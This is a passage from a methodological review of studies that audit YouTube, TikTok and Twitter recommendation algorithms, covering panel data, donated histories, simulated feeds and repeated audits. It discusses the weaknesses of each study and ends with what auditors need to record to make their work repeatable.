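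This revises the 2022 result, which came from fixed rules alone. However, the earlier version compared liberals with conservatives, while the later one compares Republicans with everyone else, which could hide a small difference.

Two features of the new study may explain why its result also differs from those of the audits in which a partisan or conspiracist history changed YouTube's recommendations. Party membership is a weak guide to what someone watches on YouTube, whereas the automated accounts in those audits had watched little except partisan or conspiracist videos. The design also favours the current video over the history, since every participant began at an assigned video. Brown and colleagues found that the ideology of the current video strongly predicted that of the next recommendations, and that the influence of earlier videos faded quickly.

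The participants' histories were real, but the researchers could not assign them. If Republicans and Democrats had received different recommendations under fixed rules, the cause might have been age or location rather than politics. The study also used a convenience sample and observed each person for only one session.

### How people reach extreme videos

Panel studies record what people do without assigning them any task. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. To label political channels, they drew on lists compiled by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev for their crawls.

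News of all kinds made up 11% of viewing. About 0.05% of users watched mainly far-right political channels, and this group did not grow, but far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. These shares are small, but the researchers estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos at least once in an average month.

To see how viewers arrived at these videos, Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at the page each person had visited just before. For far-right videos, it was another website in 41% of cases, another YouTube video in 36%, and the YouTube homepage in 8%. They treat only the 36% as possible effects of recommendations, but the homepage also consists largely of recommendations, and adding it brings the figure to 44%. The same total is 51% for mainstream left-leaning channels and 41% for centrist ones, so recommendations do not seem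 to play an unusually large part in far-right viewing.

The researchers also reasoned that if recommendations were leading people to the far right, far-right videos would become more common towards the end of a viewing session. They found no such increase in sessions of at least 20 videos. This is good evidence against a rapid shift within one evening, but not against a slow change over months. It is also weak evidence about most visits, since 80% of sessions consisted of a single video.

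Three of the panel's four years came before YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend harmful misinformation less often, which gives the panel an advantage over most later studies. Its main weakness is that the records leave out recommendations people ignored.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) filled this gap. From July to December 2020, a browser extension saved copies of the YouTube pages that 1,181 American participants opened, including the recommendations. The researchers distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which roughly correspond to the "anti-woke" channels in the earlier panel study.

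Only 6.1% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched at least one from an alternative channel. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. An auditor can create as many accounts with an extremist history as the platform allows, but a panel of real users may contain only a handful of such viewers.

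To find out how often recommendations led people somewhere more extreme, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
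| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By the strictest definition, this happened in one visit out of 10,000. The researchers call their figures lower bounds, partly because some people may have found and subscribed to extreme channels through recommendations before the study began. The definition also counts only the start of a new interest, so someone who discovers a channel through a recommendation, subscribes, and then follows 100 more recommendations to it adds one case to the last row.

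These results fit the audits with automated accounts better than they might seem to. When participants watched a video from an extremist channel, 41% of the recommendations were for other extremist channels. When they watched mainstream news or ordinary videos, which made up 96% of views, such recommendations were very rare. The automated accounts showed how YouTube responds to a kind of viewing that was unusual among the panel participants.

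### How much of a TikTok feed is personalised

Under EU data protection law, people can request their viewing history from a platform and donate it to researchers. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used histories that other researchers had collected from 347 TikTok users. They analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many.

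They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions linking it to the user's earlier activity. For example, it might come from a creator who had appeared in the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with a recent video the user had liked or watched to the end.

Some videos meet these conditions by chance, because many creators use the same hashtags. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the videos between users, so that one person's hundredth video might become someone else's hundredth. In the shuffled feeds, 20% of videos still counted as personalised, compared with just over 50% in the real ones. They concluded that TikTok personalises between 30% and 50% of videos, with the lower figure obtained by subtracting the 20%.

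This subtraction removes too much, because chance matches matter only among videos that are not personalised. If p is the personalised share and 20% of the other videos match by chance, then

observed share = p + 0.2 × (1 − p).

With an observed share of 50%, p is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

A more serious weakness of the shuffling is that two users may have watched their hundredth videos months apart. If football filled everyone's feed during a World Cup, the football videos would match one another in the real feeds but much less often in the shuffled ones, and the method would count this shared trend as personalisation. The method can also miss personalisation, since TikTok may match a video to someone's interests without any shared hashtag or creator.

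Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random or by a simple rule. In these accounts' feeds, 31% of videos counted as personalised. This suggests that accounts without consistent interests receive a less personalised feed than real people do. Part of the difference, however, comes from how personalised videos were defined, because three of the five accounts never liked a video or followed anyone, which left fewer ways for their videos to count as personalised.

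The same circularity affects the finding that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation, because the definition of personalisation counts links to liked videos and followed creators. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the least personalised quarter, but people may also like more videos because their feed already suits them. Boeker and Urman avoided this problem by choosing which accounts would like or follow.

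### Whether recommendations change opinions

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants that tested whether recommendations change attitudes. The researchers built a website that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and controlled what it recommended.

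In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their views. A week later, they started with an assigned video and repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others they were evenly split. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views again. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

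The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The assigned starting videos did shift the opinions of people with moderate views, so the survey could detect at least some changes of opinion.

The two sets of recommendations differed only modestly, however. Someone who clicked at random would stay on the same side three times out of four instead of two out of four. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version with three of the experiments, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also acknowledge practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. An effect too small to measure after 23 minutes might matter if it accumulated over years.

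Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. The seven-week experiment on X, in which people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions, suggests that longer exposure can matter, though it also involved a different platform and different content. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging YouTube's recommendation algorithm towards balanced news changed what these users watched but had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

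### A simulated Twitter

Auditors of a real platform rarely know the right answer, so they can't check whether their method would find it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, therefore simulated a platform with a ranking rule they knew. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets they saw and which ones they liked or retweeted. The researchers trained models on the behaviour of 739 Twitter users to predict how likely a given user was to like or retweet a given tweet.

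They then simulated the feeds of 6,363 French Twitter accounts for 15 days in March 2023. At each visit, the simulation gathered recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. It ranked these tweets once by the predicted chance of a like plus that of a retweet, and once by time.

The researchers could use this platform to test two settings that auditors often choose arbitrarily: how many accounts a sock puppet follows and how many tweets it reads per session. The table shows the median age of the tweets in each feed.

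| Set-up | Chronological feed (minutes) | Engagement-ranked feed (minutes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 10 to 100 accounts | 166 | 287 | 121 |
| Follows as many accounts as real users do | 47 | 271 | 224 |
| Reads 10 tweets | 25 | 269 | 244 |
| Reads 50 tweets | 67 | 271 | 204 |

An auditor whose accounts follow few others would find little more than half of the difference between the feeds that real users experience. Such accounts have few new tweets to see, so even their chronological feed soon goes back several hours. About three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the accounts in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60. The paper states at one point that following few accounts exaggerates the difference, but its figures and discussion support the opposite.

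Short sessions exaggerate the difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds, because ranking mainly affects which tweets come first. If 100 tweets are available, two feeds may have almost nothing in common in the first ten, but someone who reads all 100 will see the same tweets in both. With ten tweets per session, authors in the engagement-ranked feed were 40% less varied than in the chronological one, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length. The median session in the volunteers' data had 30 tweets.

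The simulation also showed how an average across all users can mislead. Overall, the engagement-ranked feed contained 70% more tweets from far-right members of parliament than the chronological feed, and right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones. These figures could lead an auditor to conclude that the platform favours the right, even though the ranking rule's only information about a tweet's politics was what could be inferred from who followed whom and from past likes and retweets.

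When the researchers divided users by political leaning, they found that the feed mostly favoured politicians who were politically close to each user. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the ranking "merely favors" content that fits users' preferences. But far-left users also saw about twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians, which the researchers attribute to a shared hostility towards elites.

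Morosini and colleagues' result on X passes this check, because right-leaning posts were more common in the algorithmic feed for both left- and right-leaning personas.

Auditors can't use the simulated figures to correct the results of a real audit. The feeds contained no posts from accounts that users did not follow, and the ranking did not adapt to what users did during the 15 days. Twitter's own researchers had also found more amplification of politicians than the simulation produced. But an auditor can use such a platform to find out which way a setting is likely to bias the results.

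### Repeating audits of TikTok

In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated parts of the audits by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They ran pairs of new accounts on TikTok's website, normally for four sessions of 250 videos each. In most pairs, one account served as a control, and the other had a different location, watched some videos for longer, liked videos or followed creators.

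The researchers could not simply rerun the old programs. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code did not work. TikTok had also changed its web pages, and it changed them several more times during the new audit. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a live stream, so the scripts had to recognise both. The researchers also had to replace hashtags about a 2021 sports event. The work took about nine person-months.

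TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. They suspect that their proxy servers, which were supposed to give each account an internet address in a chosen country, contributed to the bans. Some of these servers were not in the country the provider had stated.

| Earlier finding | Result in 2025 | Problem with the comparison |
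|---|---|---|
| Following creators affects the feed most (Boeker and Urman) | Watching for longer affects it most | TikTok's records lacked the likes and follows of most accounts |
| Identical accounts have about a third of posts in common (Boeker and Urman) | Average similarity of 10% | The new figure measures shared hashtags, not shared posts |
| TikTok personalises 30–50% of videos (Vombatkere and colleagues) | 36% of videos had a hashtag from the account's list of interests | The list included common hashtags such as "fun" and "love" |
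| Location has a strong effect (Boeker and Urman) | Strong effect again | Its size depends heavily on how one compares hashtags |

The two similarity figures measure different things, so the fall to 10% does not support Mosnar and colleagues' interpretation that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse. Videos within a single account's feed had an average hashtag similarity of only about 20%, so two accounts with identical feeds would also score far below 100%.

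The agreement on the personalised share is equally loose. An account with no interests would also receive some videos with these popular hashtags, and the researchers did not subtract that share.

#### Two measures, opposite answers

The change in the ranking of likes, follows and viewing time is the most important result, but also the least certain. By one measure, the 2025 data even support the earlier ranking. Researchers expect personalisation to replace viral videos with more specialised ones, which lowers the average number of plays. Between the first and last 125 videos, this average fell by 67% for accounts that liked or followed at random, compared with 18% for their controls. It fell by only 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38% for their controls.

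Comparing hashtags gave the opposite result. The feeds of accounts that watched for longer became less similar to their controls' feeds, while the feeds of accounts that liked at random became more similar.

After the audit, the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts. The viewing histories matched the scripts almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, so TikTok was probably not singling out bots. If TikTok did not use the likes and follows, they can't have caused the 67% fall, which is probably noise. The controls' falls ranged from 18% to 66%, which also suggests that the measure is unreliable.

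The old ranking did not recur, perhaps because TikTok changed its recommender system, or perhaps only because it stopped recording likes and follows from the website. Following did affect the feed in 2021, so TikTok probably used those actions then. The evidence for viewing time is also weak, because hashtag similarity changed by only one or two percentage points.

The repeat also suggests a new explanation for an odd result from 2021, when accounts that watched 25% of each selected video diverged from their twins faster than accounts that watched 75%. Mosnar and colleagues found that the earlier scripts had sometimes played a smaller fraction of each selected video than of the other videos. TikTok may have treated the shorter viewing as a sign of dislike and changed the feed accordingly.

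### What an audit has to record

A full list of settings would have prevented only some of these problems. To make an audit repeatable, researchers also need to keep and, where privacy allows, publish:

- the complete code, including how long accounts watch videos outside their supposed interests;
- every list of recommendations, with the time, the order, and each item's description and hashtags, since many posts later disappear;
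- copies of some of the pages, so that others can check whether the script misread a new layout;
- all bans and failed sessions, by group, and the true location of each proxy server;
- the platform's own record of what the accounts did, where the law allows researchers to request it;
- the results for control pairs, and the code that compares the lists.

The lists of recommendations are particularly valuable because later researchers can apply new measures to old data. If Boeker and Urman had published the posts their accounts received, Mosnar and colleagues could have calculated hashtag similarity for 2021 and checked whether it had really fallen.

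### Which findings last

Neutral collection is easier to repeat. Faddoul and colleagues' program visited YouTube every day for 16 months, with no accounts for YouTube to ban and no profiles to rebuild. The conspiratorial share of recommendations changed greatly within months, though, so anyone who quotes a figure from neutral collection should give its date. Neutral collection can also become impossible if a platform starts to require a login or closes an interface, as YouTube did with the one for its recommendation data.

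Audits with built profiles have more parts that can fail, and a team that repeats one often has to choose new topics, accounts and videos. Even so, several YouTube audits by different teams have found that an account that watches conspiracy or misinformation videos often receives more of them. The size of the effect varied with the topic and where YouTube displayed the recommendations. On TikTok, a strong effect of location recurred after more than three years, but the ranking of user actions by their effect did not. These few repeats suggest that the direction of a large effect lasts longer than its exact size or its rank among other effects.

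Repeating personalised and non-personalised scraping together would make changes easier to interpret. Suppose conspiracy videos make up 2% of recommendations for a visitor with no history and 20% for an account that watches many of them. If the figures a year later are 2% and 10%, the platform has probably changed how it responds to that history. If they are 1% and 10%, both have halved, perhaps because people are uploading fewer conspiracy videos or because the platform is demoting them for everyone. An outside auditor would need separate data on new uploads to tell these causes apart.
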